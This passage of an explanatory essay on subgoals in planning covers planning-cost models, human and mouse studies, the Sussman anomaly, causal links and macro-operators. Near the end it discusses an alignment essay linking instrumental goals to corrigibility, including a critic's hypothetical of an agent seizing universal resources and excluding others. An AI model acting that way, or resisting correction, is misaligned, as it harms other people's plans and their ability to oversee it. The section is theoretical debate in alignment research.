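and the best set is the one with the highest value. One set has to serve all of the agent's trips. In an earlier version of the framework, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, point out that a downtown station is a good subgoal because it lies on the way to many places, while a friend's house across town is only useful for visiting that friend.

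Suppose the traveller is at a crossroads in the foreign city. One of the four streets leads to her hotel, four blocks away, and the other three are dead ends, each three blocks long. She doesn't know which street is the right one. She searches her map breadth-first, examining the nearest places first and equally distant places in random order. Without a subgoal, she examines the crossroads, then four places at each of the first three distances, and finally the hotel, for a total of 14 places. The walk is four blocks, so the value is −14 − 4 = −18.

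Now suppose she knows the café two blocks along the right street. To find it on the map, she examines the crossroads, the four places one block away and, on average, 2.5 of the four places two blocks away, or 7.5 in all. Starting again from the café, she examines the café itself, its two neighbours and, on average, 1.5 of the two places two blocks off (the hotel and the crossroads), or 4.5. The two searches come to 12, and the value is −16. The same calculation for the other places on her street gives:

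| Subgoal | Places examined on the way to it | Places examined from there to the hotel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 14 | −18 |
| One block along | 3.5 | 9.5 | −17 |
| Two blocks along | 7.5 | 4.5 | −16 |
| Three blocks along | 11.5 | 2.5 | −18 |

On the way back from the hotel, she has only one street to follow, so she examines five places and walks four blocks, which is worth −9. Going by way of the café would be worth −11.5, so she ignores the café. If she makes both trips equally often, V(Z) is −12.5 with the café and −13.5 without it.

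These equations give each place examined the same weight as each block walked. This weighting is a choice, and it matters most when a subgoal lies off the shortest route. The more effort an agent needs to think, relative to walking, the longer the detour through familiar ground it should accept.

### Why a midpoint helps one planner and harms another

The café helped because the number of places the traveller has to examine rises steeply near the end of a long search. The effect is larger on an open grid, where about 2d² places lie within d steps of the start. A search to half the distance therefore covers a quarter as many places, and two such searches cover half as many as one long search. In an example from Correa and colleagues (2020), a breadth-first search across an open grid visited 49 states without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. A\*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance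 to examine promising states first, went from 28 states to 13. In a plain corridor, the number of places grows only in proportion to the distance, so a midpoint saves nothing.

A random walk is the opposite case. At each step it moves to a random neighbouring state until it hits its target, and it keeps no record of where it has been. Consider a square block with corners A, B, C and D. A walker that starts at A and has to reach C, the opposite corner, takes four steps on average. If it has to visit B first, it takes six on average, three to reach B and three more to get from B to C.

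The two extra steps come from the walks that would have missed B. One time in three, the walker reaches C through D without passing B. If B is a required subgoal, the walker then has to find B and return to C, which takes six more steps on average. Because this happens in a third of walks, it adds two steps to the overall average. Correa and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that a subgoal never shortens a random walk. It leaves the length unchanged only if it is a landmark, meaning a state that every route to the goal passes through.

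The best subgoals for a problem can therefore depend on the planner. In the Tower of Hanoi, the 2020 version of the framework selects one bottleneck and two of the states next to it for a breadth-first planner, and three bottlenecks at equal distances from one another for an A\* planner.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (Caselli et al., 2026) tested how much intermediate targets help by keeping a trained predictor fixed and changing only the planner's target. One planner, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps the most promising and samples again near those. It succeeded in 9.2 per cent of trials when it scored sequences against the final goal, 55.7 per cent when it scored them against an intermediate target proposed by a trained network, and 59.8 per cent when the intermediate target came straight from recorded experience. Another planner succeeded in 67.0 per cent of trials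 with the final goal and about 84 per cent with either kind of intermediate target. The better planner therefore gained less, and the predictor's limitations do not fully explain the cross-entropy method's poor results with the final goal.

### Finding the best set

Choosing subgoals by how much planning they require is difficult because measuring this takes more planning than the subgoals would save. For every candidate set, the agent has to run its search method between many pairs of states. The number of candidate sets also grows quickly with the number of states, and a map of 1,000 states has about 8 × 10¹² sets of five subgoals.

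In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2019), Yuu Jinnai and colleagues studied planning by value iteration, in which the agent applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. They asked how hard it is to find the smallest set of extended actions, each leading from one state to another, that lets the values settle within a given number of rounds. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even when the outcome of every action is certain, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best set. They also gave an efficient method whose answer is never worse than the best by more than a known factor. The proof concerns value iteration, so it doesn't automatically cover Correa's equations for other search methods, but those equations pose a very similar problem.

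An agent could instead choose subgoals using a simple measure that happens to track how much computation planning takes. Correa and colleagues (2022) tested such measures on all 11,117 ways of connecting eight states into a single undirected map, scoring every state as the only subgoal. Their main search method was iterative deepening, which follows routes to a depth of one step, then starts again with a depth of two, and so on until it finds the goal. It resembles a strategy the psychologist Adriaan de Groot proposed in his studies of chess players. The scores for this method agreed closely with betweenness centrality, while those for a random walk agreed with degree centrality.

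Nobody has yet proved why iterative deepening and betweenness agree. There is a proof that the cost of a random walk ranks subgoals in the same order as QCut, but it covers only maps on which every state has the same number of neighbours, and it keeps only the largest term in the cost formula. This gives some justification for using bottlenecks as a low-compute approximation of planning cost, but how good the approximation is depends on the planner.

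### What people choose

Solway and colleagues tested their criterion on people. In one experiment, participants learned a small network of places and said where they would put a bus stop to help them make deliveries. They overwhelmingly chose the bottlenecks. In another, they had to name places along a route and tended to name bottlenecks first. In a third, they were quicker to confirm that a place was on the best route if it was a bottleneck.

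These results can't distinguish between the theories, because nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the bottleneck on such maps. The bus-stop map is an exception, and it is awkward for the theory that people choose subgoals to reduce planning. When Correa and colleagues applied their 2020 model to it with breadth-first search, no subgoal reduced the amount of planning needed, so the model predicted that people would use none. They suggested that the bus-stop question may measure something other than how people break up a problem for planning, which may be right, but the same explanation could be used to defend a theory that had failed a test.

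Their 2022 experiment used a much wider range of maps. Of the 11,117 maps, 1,676 had at least ten trips of three or more steps, and the researchers drew 30 of those maps at random. They recruited participants in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 met a criterion set in advance, which required their routes in the second half of the longer practice trips to average no more than 175 per cent of the shortest possible length. That left between 21 and 30 people for each map.

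Each participant learned one map by moving around it. The places appeared as icons in a circle, in random order, so their positions on the screen did not show how far apart they were on the map. Participants could see only the links from their current place, except after every four trips, when they could study all the links. Half of the 60 trips went to a neighbouring place, and the other half were longer. The researchers chose the short trips to even out how often people visited each place, since otherwise people might have named the most familiar place and appeared to confirm the theory. Participants did learn the map, as their routes on the longer trips fell from 136 per cent of the shortest length in the first half of training to 120 per cent in the second.

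Participants then answered three kinds of question. In the implicit probe, they planned a route for each of ten trips and chose a place they would visit along the way. Next, in the explicit probe, they saw the same trips in a different order and said which place they would set as a subgoal, or chose the goal itself if they would set none. Last, they named one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

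The table shows how much better each account predicts the answers than random guessing does, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher numbers mean better predictions. The table includes the criteria already described and a proposal by Momchil Tomov and colleagues, in *Discovery of Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Planning* (2020), that people infer how a map divides into regions, expecting many links within a region and few between regions.

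| Account | Explicit probe | Implicit probe | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description (Solway) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred regions (Tomov) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Degree centrality | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
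| QCut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Correa and colleagues distinguish normative accounts, which derive subgoals from their purpose, from heuristics, which only give a rule for picking them. Planning cost with iterative deepening was the best normative account on all three questions, but betweenness centrality, a heuristic, was the best of all. The top of the ranking was the same for predicting which of several equally short routes people had taken during training.

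The researchers conclude that people may use something like betweenness as an approximation to planning cost. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which people favour central, well-connected places, and planning cost predicts their answers only because it also ranks those places highly. Betweenness is also hard to calculate because it requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and the researchers doubt that participants did this.

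The comparison with the rival accounts isn't quite even either. Solway's and Tomov's accounts return regions, so Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn regions into subgoals. For Solway's, they gave every state on a border the same score. Where the bottleneck is a single place rather than a road between two places, this spreads the prediction over several states and makes the account look worse than a different translation might have. They preregistered only the comparison between Solway's account and the one based on the computation that planning takes with iterative deepening, and added the others afterwards.

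The probes are limited because they record what people say about subgoals minutes after the trips those subgoals were supposed to help with. The researchers separated the trips from the probes because someone who has just named a subgoal may go through it to be consistent. People's answers are linked to their behaviour, but only weakly. When a participant had earlier taken one of several equally short routes, that route included the place they later named on the explicit probe 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent if they had chosen among the routes at random. The implicit probe also required everyone to name a place, including people who would have planned the whole trip at once.

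Participants also read on screen during training that setting subgoals might be helpful, and the tutorial illustrated the idea with a road trip across the country and a subgoal halfway. That example might well have led some of them to prefer central places. And with only eight places to learn, a participant can remember most of the map, so it is hard to say whether the same preferences would hold in a city.

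One result suggests that subgoals helped. People who more often chose the goal itself on the explicit probe, and so reported no subgoal, had taken somewhat longer routes in training (correlation 0.29). But this compares different people, and the better navigators may have been more willing to name a subgoal.

### Subgoals in mice and in the brain

Researchers have to infer a mouse's subgoals from where it runs. Philip Shamash and colleagues, in *Mice Learn Multi-step Routes by Memorizing Subgoal Locations* (2021), put mice in an arena where an obstacle blocked the direct path to a shelter, then startled them into running for the shelter. At first, the mice ran towards the shelter and found their way round the obstacle when they reached it. Within about twenty minutes, they were running straight to the obstacle's edge and turning there towards the shelter.

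The researchers then took the obstacle away. Although the mice could now see and use the direct path, many kept running to the place where the edge had been, so they must have remembered its location. The mice that learned this subgoal were those that had earlier happened to run to the edge on their way to the shelter, when nothing was chasing them. Neither a habit of repeating movements nor a complete internal map explained which mice learned it.

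In *Mice Identify Subgoal Locations through an Action-driven Mapping Process* (2023), the same group tested whether those practice runs caused the mice to learn the subgoal. While the mice explored, the equipment interrupted their runs towards the edge of the obstacle by stimulating the brain. These mice didn't learn the subgoal, but interrupting other movements didn't prevent the learning. This is stronger evidence than the human studies provide, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

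The edge of an obstacle is a good subgoal by most of the criteria here, because the shortest paths around the obstacle all touch an edge. But the mice remembered a conspicuous place they had run to, and don't seem to have scored the possible locations. In an arena with one obstacle, this procedure finds the same states as betweenness with almost no computation, but it goes wrong when the obstacle disappears.

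José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), looked for signs that the brain tracks progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the final goal. Participants steered a truck on a screen to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a position that was further from the truck but left the total journey, via the package to the house, the same length.

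An agent that values states only by the Bellman equation would not react here, because the expected cost of finishing the delivery is the same. For an agent that also scores itself on reaching the subgoal, the change is bad news. In one study with scalp electrodes and two with brain scans, researchers found responses like those that usually follow bad news about a reward, including activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that earlier work had connected with learning from rewards. This supports the idea that people evaluate subgoals separately. It doesn't show how people choose subgoals, because the game supplied the subgoal, and the package was a landmark that every delivery had to include.

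### Subgoals inside trained sequence models

In all these cases the researchers knew which states to look for or could compute them from a map. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, asked whether a neural network could find subgoals in recorded behaviour that doesn't label them. They trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. Some agents moved around a grid of 49 cells with walls, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for what the agents were trying to reach.

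Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and adds to them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to identify the agent's current subgoal in the grid world from these numbers. The classifiers became more confident as the network processed more of the agent's moves, and they worked well from about the fourth of the six layers onwards. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also trained, for each subgoal, a small linear change to the activations near the middle of the network. Applying the right changes in the right order made the network carry out longer tasks than any in its training, with the subgoals in new combinations.

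They still had to supply the labels for this. To remove the need for labels, they added a second network, the metacontroller, which steers the first by choosing such changes and deciding when to replace one with another. During training, it received the whole sequence, including what came later, and had to help the first network predict actions while passing it as little information as possible. Holding one instruction steady for a long stretch and then replacing it turned out to require the least information. The replacements came almost exactly when the agent switched subgoals.

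This resembles the shortest-description criterion, by which a subgoal is worth marking if a single instruction, such as "heading for blue", accounts for the next thirty actions. The match depended on keeping the first network fixed after it was trained. When both networks trained together, the metacontroller usually gave one instruction at the start and never changed it. So the division into subgoals came from what the first network had already learned, and pressure to compress wasn't enough to produce it in joint training.

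The subgoals then made new tasks learnable. In the grid world, each training task had three subgoals. The test task had six, ordered so that no consecutive pair had occurred in training, and the agent received a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. An agent that varied its individual actions at random had roughly one chance in a million of doing so, and standard reinforcement learning made no progress. An agent that instead varied the metacontroller's instructions, and so tried out sequences of subgoals, reached a high success rate. Earlier methods and weakened versions of the new one failed to learn within a million attempts.

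Kobayashi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of this advantage, because they designed the tasks around subgoals. Another reason for caution is that the network only had to recognise the subgoals that the recorded agents were pursuing, not choose good ones itself. If the agents had habitually taken a pointless detour, a network that predicts them well would presumably have learned the detour too.

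As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication. Programmers have released an open-source version of the method, *metacontroller-pytorch*, on PyPI, with training code for a different grid world. Its page describes the original coloured-cell task as work in progress.

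## Putting subgoals in order and keeping them from undoing one another

An agent can choose good subgoals and still fail because achieving one of them undoes another. The traveller's main subgoals have a natural order, since she has to be at the airport before she can board. But a goal often consists of several conditions that must all hold at the end, so the agent has to decide which to work on first.

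The standard example is a puzzle with three blocks, which Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B stand on a table, with C on top of A. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Its goal is a tower that meets two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C".

Suppose the agent starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. It can't then move B onto C with A on top, so it has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal. If it starts with "B on C" instead, it needs only one move, because both blocks are clear. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three, and the agent can't free it without taking B off C.

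If the agent redoes whatever it has broken, it finishes the tower in five moves when it starts with "A on B" and seven when it starts with "B on C". The shortest plan takes three: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first move clears A for "A on B", but the agent has to achieve "B on C" before it moves A onto B. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this plan. Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly.

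### Serializable subgoals

In *Planning as Search*, Korf called subgoals that don't cause this trouble serializable. Brafman and Domshlak (2011), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, restate his definition: subgoals are serializable if there is an order in which the agent can always achieve them one after another without violating an earlier one. The word "always" rules out Sussman's blocks. An agent that happens to put C on the table first can achieve "B on C" and then "A on B", but if it achieves "B on C" in the most direct way, it can't then achieve "A on B" without taking B off C.

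*Regression Planning Networks* (2019) trains a neural network to predict how subgoals depend on one another. Following Korf, it sorts sets of subgoals into four types. The agent can complete independent subgoals in any order, and serializable ones in some fixed order. If it has to complete a few subgoals together, such as having a pan on the stove and having it hot, those subgoals form a block and the set is block-serializable. If all the subgoals belong to one block, the set is non-serializable.

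Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld (1994) classified sets of subgoals by how much their order matters. Subgoals are trivially serializable if every order works. They are laboriously serializable if some order works but enough others fail that a planner may waste a lot of effort trying them. Ten subgoals, for example, have 3,628,800 possible orders.

An order of subgoals can work without giving the shortest plan. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) defines a stricter property, optimal serializability, which requires that any shortest plan for the first few conditions can be extended into a shortest plan for those conditions and the next one. For example, before a robot hand can lift A off B, A must be clear and the hand must be empty. Clearing A uses the hand, so the agent should clear A first and then empty the hand.

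The subgoals being ordered also don't have to be conditions in the goal. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* defines a serialization as a relation between states that determines which later states count as progress. Its main requirement is that repeated progress can't bring the agent back to a state it has already left. With Sussman's blocks, getting C onto the table could count as progress, although it is neither of the original subgoals.

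### Finding an order

Brafman and Domshlak study problems in which each action changes only one variable, as when a command sets a single valve or switch. They draw a causal graph, with an arrow from p to q if changing q requires p to have a particular value. If the arrows never form a loop, they say, the subgoals are serializable. They show that even then the order may not be obvious, and the agent may not be able to achieve the subgoals very quickly. Weld had suggested otherwise in 1999, arguing that the agent would be quick because it never has to backtrack.

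Weld had in mind a planner that Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak built for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft. It quickly worked out an order from the causal graph. This was safe because every action was reversible, so the planner could undo any side effect. Brafman and Domshlak report that without reversibility, the method works only if the graph is a single chain. They give a more careful algorithm for a wider class of graphs. It runs in polynomial time if the graph is a tree when the directions of its arrows are ignored and no variable depends directly on more than a fixed number of others.

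Outside that class, finding an order can be as hard as solving a difficult logic puzzle. For example, an agent might have a list of statements, each with a "true" switch and a "false" switch. All the switches start off, and the agent must turn them all on without turning any off again. A statement counts as true while only its "true" switch is on, and as false while only its "false" switch is on. The agent also has a row of lamps, each with three conditions such as "statement 1 is true" or "statement 4 is false", and it can light a lamp only while at least one of that lamp's conditions holds.

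To light every lamp, the agent has to choose which switch of each pair comes first, which amounts to choosing a truth value for each statement. This is 3-SAT, a problem with no known algorithm that is efficient in every case. Even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, although the causal graph has no loops and at most one directed path between any two variables.

Knowing the order may not help much either. Suppose an agent starts with a row of n switches, all off, and the goal is to have only the last one on. It can flip the first switch at any time, but it can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and any before that are off. The subgoals are serializable if the agent works from the last switch to the first. With three switches, it proceeds as follows.

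| Subgoal | Switches flipped | Switches 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 3 on | 1, 2, 1, 3 | off, on, on |
| Switch 2 off | 1, 2 | on, off, on |
| Switch 1 off | 1 | off, off, on |

The agent never undoes a subgoal after achieving it, but it still goes through all eight combinations of the switches. For n switches, the shortest plan takes 2ⁿ − 1 flips, which is 1,048,575 for twenty switches. No shorter plan exists here, whereas in Bäckström and Jonsson's problem with pairs of switches, there was a short plan but a bad hierarchy kept the planner from finding it.

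Brafman and Domshlak explain the length by the number of paths in the causal graph. In a plan without redundant steps, a variable changes at most once, plus once for every path from it to another variable. Switch 1 has one path to switch 2 and two paths to switch 3 (one direct and one through switch 2), so it changes up to four times. Switch 2 changes up to twice and switch 3 once, giving the seven flips in the table. If the number of paths between any two variables is polynomially bounded, so is the length of the shortest plan, but finding that plan can still be NP-complete.

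Planners can look for partial orders with quick tests before they start. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) describes three such tests from earlier work, each of which gives a reason to achieve A before B:

- Every plan for B achieves A along the way. The traveller can't board without first passing security.
- Any plan for A destroys B. If she has to open her suitcase to get at the shirt she wants to iron, she should iron it before closing the suitcase.
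- Achieving B makes A impossible. Once she has checked in the suitcase, she can't put anything else in it.

The paper also proposes a heuristic that takes almost no computation time and finds the orderings in the problems the paper considers. Such a heuristic can't remove the difficulty in the worst case, but in problems with a more ordinary structure it can keep the planner from trying many orders that won't work.

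### Protecting a link

A planner can also leave two actions unordered until it has a reason to put one before the other. Earl Sacerdoti introduced this approach, called partial-order planning, in 1975. The planner gradually adds actions and constraints to a plan, which Weld calls refinement in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (1994).

Whenever one action supplies a condition that another needs, the planner records both actions and the condition. Planning researchers call this record a causal link, though unlike the links in the traveller's chain, it carries no probability. The condition must stay true until the second action uses it. A third action threatens the link if it would make the condition false and the plan so far allows it to happen between the other two.

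In Sussman's puzzle, the planner needs three actions and records five links. "Start" stands for the initial position.

| Supplier | Condition | Action that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is clear | Move C to the table |
| Start | B is clear | Put B on C |
| Start | C is clear | Put B on C |
| Move C to the table | A is clear | Put A on B |
| Start | B is clear | Put A on B |

Putting B on C covers C, which has to be clear when the agent moves it to the table. That action can't come before the start of the plan, so it must come after C has moved. Putting A on B covers B, which has to be clear when the agent puts it on C, so A must move after B. Only the three-move plan, which moves C, then B, then A, satisfies both constraints. The planner finds it without trying either of the orders that fail, because it treats the two subgoals as parts of one unfinished plan.

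Demotion moves a threat before the supplier, and promotion moves it after the action that needs the condition. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) adds a third repair, separation, for actions with details still open. Suppose an action is specified only as "move C somewhere". It would threaten "B is clear" if C ended up on top of B, so the planner adds the constraint that C must go somewhere else. If no repair works, the planner has to back up and choose a different supplier or action.

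Whether subgoals are trivially serializable depends on the planner as well as the problem. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two subgoals as trivially serializable for a class of plans if the agent can extend every plan in that class for one of them into a plan for both. For example, a fixed sequence that achieves "B on C" in one move can't be extended by adding moves at the end, but a partial-order plan with the same move can be extended because the planner is free to insert an earlier one.

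This freedom requires the planner to check for threats each time it changes the plan. Minton, Bresina and Drummond, in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, found that the advantage of partial-order planning, which researchers had long taken for granted, can depend critically on the search strategy and the structure of the search space. *Evaluating the tradeoffs in partial-order planning algorithms* compares three planners, one that guards a subgoal against all threats, one that guards against some and one that guards against none, to find out what determines which performs best.

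### Side effects further along the chain

In the passport case, the traveller reached her subgoal in a condition that made it useless. Yudkowsky (2002) uses the term "distant entanglements" for cases where an action has an effect beyond the subgoal it serves. In one kind, the action leads to the next two states, but a side effect blocks the later step that gives those states their value.

Suppose the traveller has £50 in cash and needs it for a visa fee when she lands. With the new road open, a taxi is worth about 77, compared with 70.9 for walking to the station. But the driver takes only cash. If she pays him, she reaches the airport and boards the plane as planned, but she can't enter the country, so the taxi is actually worth nothing.

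She could narrow her subgoals, as she did with the passport, but she would then have to add "with £50" to every state from the taxi to the border. A causal link needs only its two ends, the cash in her wallet now and the fee on landing. Paying the driver threatens this link, and she can't pay him before she has the money or after she has landed. So she chooses another supplier, a cash machine at the airport. Paying the driver now comes before the new protected interval.

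Yudkowsky's other kind of entanglement is a side effect that blocks nothing in the plan but does more harm than the subgoal is worth. Suppose the traveller could take her neighbour's car without asking and be as likely to reach the airport by ten as she would by taxi, but her neighbour would then miss a hospital appointment. If she counts that as a loss of 90, taking the car is worth 77 − 90, or −13. A planner that only protects links would not account for this harm, because no step of the trip depends on the neighbour. Under the classical rule, she would count the harm, provided she predicts it.

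A much smaller harm would change her decision. Walking is worth 70.9, so she should leave the car alone if taking it harms anyone by more than about 6 on her scale.

Checking every action against every distant consequence would use up most of the effort that subgoals save. Global heuristics can help here too. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine has limited memory, which many unrelated actions use and many subgoals require. The machine can treat heavy memory use as a warning sign without working out which subgoal it will interfere with. The traveller can treat heavy use of her cash or phone battery the same way.

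### Constraints that come with a means

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell built a larger argument on this kind of interference in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (January 2025). They argued that an agent that wants something only as a means has reason to leave its other means intact, but an agent that wants the same thing for its own sake does not.

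They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care if the oven melts, the eggs break or the milk spills. But he has no cocoa powder and has to get some. If he smashes the eggs in his rush to the shop, he will have cocoa but won't be able to bake the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore carries implicit constraints against making the other subgoals harder, while the final goal of baking the cake does not.

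The next version of the example sets the cake in a restaurant, where the chef's final goal is the restaurant's long-term success and the cake is one customer's order. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. He also leaves clean plates and counter space for them, because their work serves the same goal as his.

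The cake case follows directly from the classical rule. The oven has value until the cake is finished, so a planner with causal links would protect it. The restaurant case goes beyond that rule because the chef has to protect conditions for plans that nobody has made yet. Although he can't list the causal links in those plans, he can guess what most of them will require.

Wentworth and Lorell see a resemblance to corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work against them. Almost every aim in the restaurant needs plates, counter space and money, so a chef who keeps these available will mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever they want. They suggest that an agent might do the same for the whole world. It might then have no final goal, only aims constrained in the way subgoals are, and it would leave room for other agents' plans and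 keep its behaviour easy to predict.

Commenters on the essay objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. Two agents that know they want the same result have reason to coordinate and to make their actions visible to each other, whether or not either is pursuing a subgoal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might happily ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. Another commenter pointed out that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The resources one group needs for its plans may not include those an outsider needs.

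One critic expected an agent without a final goal to convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for nearly everything, and saw no reason for it to let anyone else use them. The researchers replied that the critic was thinking of subagents, while their claim was about subgoals. They picture each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints against interfering with other subgoals, and hope that much the same constraints appear for many different final goals. The agent might still build robots and batteries on a large scale, but only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and it would make them available for those plans. The researchers called this a rough mental picture that they had not yet formally defined.

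The reply explains what would restrain the agent but not what would make it act. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2001, when he asked More where a chain of means would get its value. A commenter concluded that without a final goal, the agent's goals have to serve one another in a circle, so that it wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The proposal makes more sense for an agent that gets its tasks from people, but then their final goals give the tasks their value.

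Even when an agent has a final goal, the constraints may not always be worth keeping. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops every other chef from working there for a while, and may be right to do so. Opponents are a harder case, since a plan in a war or a police operation often works by making someone else's plan fail. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would lose one practical reason to avoid obstructing them.

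One commenter compared fixed constraints with having the agent check each action against the final goal before taking it. Checking takes a lot of computation when many subgoals are in progress at once, and it requires a final goal to check against. Fixed constraints avoid the checking, but he thought they usually turn out either so loose that an agent can get around them or so tight that it can hardly act. He preferred an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be, and that stops and asks a person when it might be going too far.

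### Prices inside one agent

Prices might carry the same information without forbidding anything outright. One commenter imagined a single very capable agent that still can't plan all its robots' movements together. It could set internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and anything else its subgoals compete for, look for local changes that would "make money", and adjust the prices as it went. If it noticed an unpriced side effect, such as noise or pollution, it could set a price for that too. The usual problems of real markets, such as hidden information and disputes over who should pay, wouldn't arise, because all the trading would be a calculation inside one agent.

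Suppose a kitchen has six eggs to divide between a cake and some omelettes, and each additional egg adds the following to the restaurant's success.

| Egg | Added by the cake | Added by the omelettes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 |

The best division is three eggs each, for a total of 45. A cake chef who thought only of his cake would take a fourth egg, which would add 2 to the cake but take 5 from the omelettes. A price of 4.5 per egg expresses the implicit constraint as a number. At that price, both chefs stop at three, although neither knows anything about the other's dish.

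In general, let uᵢ(xᵢ) be what subgoal i contributes to the final goal when it uses an amount xᵢ of a resource, and let T be the total available. The agent wants to maximise

Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ T

With a price p on the resource, it can split this into separate problems, one for each subgoal:

maximise uᵢ(xᵢ) − p xᵢ

With the right penalty p on each unit of the resource, the separate answers together solve the original problem. This penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much a little more of the resource would help achieve the final goal.

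Another commenter supported the idea with a theorem from economics. Every problem of allocating resources has a dual problem of pricing them, and under certain assumptions the two have the same best value. Any efficient allocation then corresponds to a set of prices at which supply equals demand. The commenter named two assumptions, that having more of a good is never worse and that nobody's demand for a good depends on who else has it. The agent can often satisfy the first by redefining the good, for example by pricing clean air instead of pollution.

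The usual proof also needs diminishing returns, as in the table of eggs. Suppose each of two chefs needs exactly four eggs for a cake worth 20, and there are six eggs. Both chefs want to bake if an egg costs less than 5, and neither does if it costs more. At exactly 5, each is indifferent, so the price can't determine which of them should bake. Many subgoals are like this, because half a bridge or half a plane ticket is no use.

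The commenters agreed that the theorem also stops applying when demands depend on one another. If people prefer whichever of two social networks most others use, there are two stable outcomes, with everyone on one network or everyone on the other. In other cases there may be no stable outcome. A rich buyer may want a handbag only while it is exclusive, and a poorer buyer may want it only while the rich buyer has it, so their demand cycles and the price never settles. An agent's subgoals can depend on one another in the same way. For example, heating a large oven may be worthwhile only if several chefs plan to use it.

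Wentworth and Lorell's side accepted the comparison with prices and said they had not expected rigid constraints anyway. In these terms, they hope that agents with very different final goals would arrive at much the same system of internal property rights. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the prices come from the contributions uᵢ, which depend on the final goal. For example, an egg will have a different price in a kitchen whose goal is good omelettes than in one whose goal is good cakes.

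Some side effects may also be too hard to quantify. A commenter gave the example of damage to an agent's reputation in a society that reacts to its actions in complicated and chaotic ways. Estimating the damage from each action might take more computation than avoiding the risk, so the agent would do better to behave cautiously by default and consider each exception separately.

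## Storing a solved chain and using it again

An agent can avoid repeating the work of ordering and protecting subgoals by storing the chains it has solved. It can store a chain as a fixed list of actions or as a rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far.

### Chains that undo subgoals and restore them

A player solving Rubik's Cube generally has to move pieces that are already in place to position the others. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, solved such puzzles with stored sequences of moves, which he called macro-operators, or macros. A macro may disturb finished subgoals partway through, but by the end it restores them and achieves one more. Earlier programs had stored macros to save search on problems they could already solve.

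His main example is the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. In the solved position, the empty square is in the centre and the tiles run clockwise from 1 in the top left corner. Suppose the empty square and tile 1 are in place, but tile 2, which belongs in the middle of the top row, is in the bottom left corner. Korf's program stores a ten-move macro for this case. Five of the ten moves shift tile 1 or tile 2:

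| Move | Tile that moves | Where it goes | Tile 1 in place afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | top middle | no |
| 4th | 2 | middle left | no |
| 7th | 2 | centre | no |
| 9th | 1 | top left | yes |
| 10th | 2 | top middle | yes |

The tenth move also returns the empty square to the centre. The macro works wherever the other six tiles are, so the program needs only one macro for each position tile 2 might be in.

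The program keeps its macros in a table, with a column for each piece and a row for each place the piece might be. It solves a puzzle without any search. It finds the first piece, looks up the macro for that piece and place, and carries it out, then does the same for the next piece.

The table is small because it has one entry for each place a piece can be in, so its size is the sum of the possibilities for each piece rather than their product. The empty square can be in nine places, tile 1 then in eight, tile 2 in seven, and so on down to three for tile 6. Once those are in place, the last two tiles must be right as well. Multiplying these numbers gives the puzzle's 181,440 solvable positions, while adding them gives 42 table entries. Seven entries are for pieces already in place and need no moves, which leaves 35 macros.

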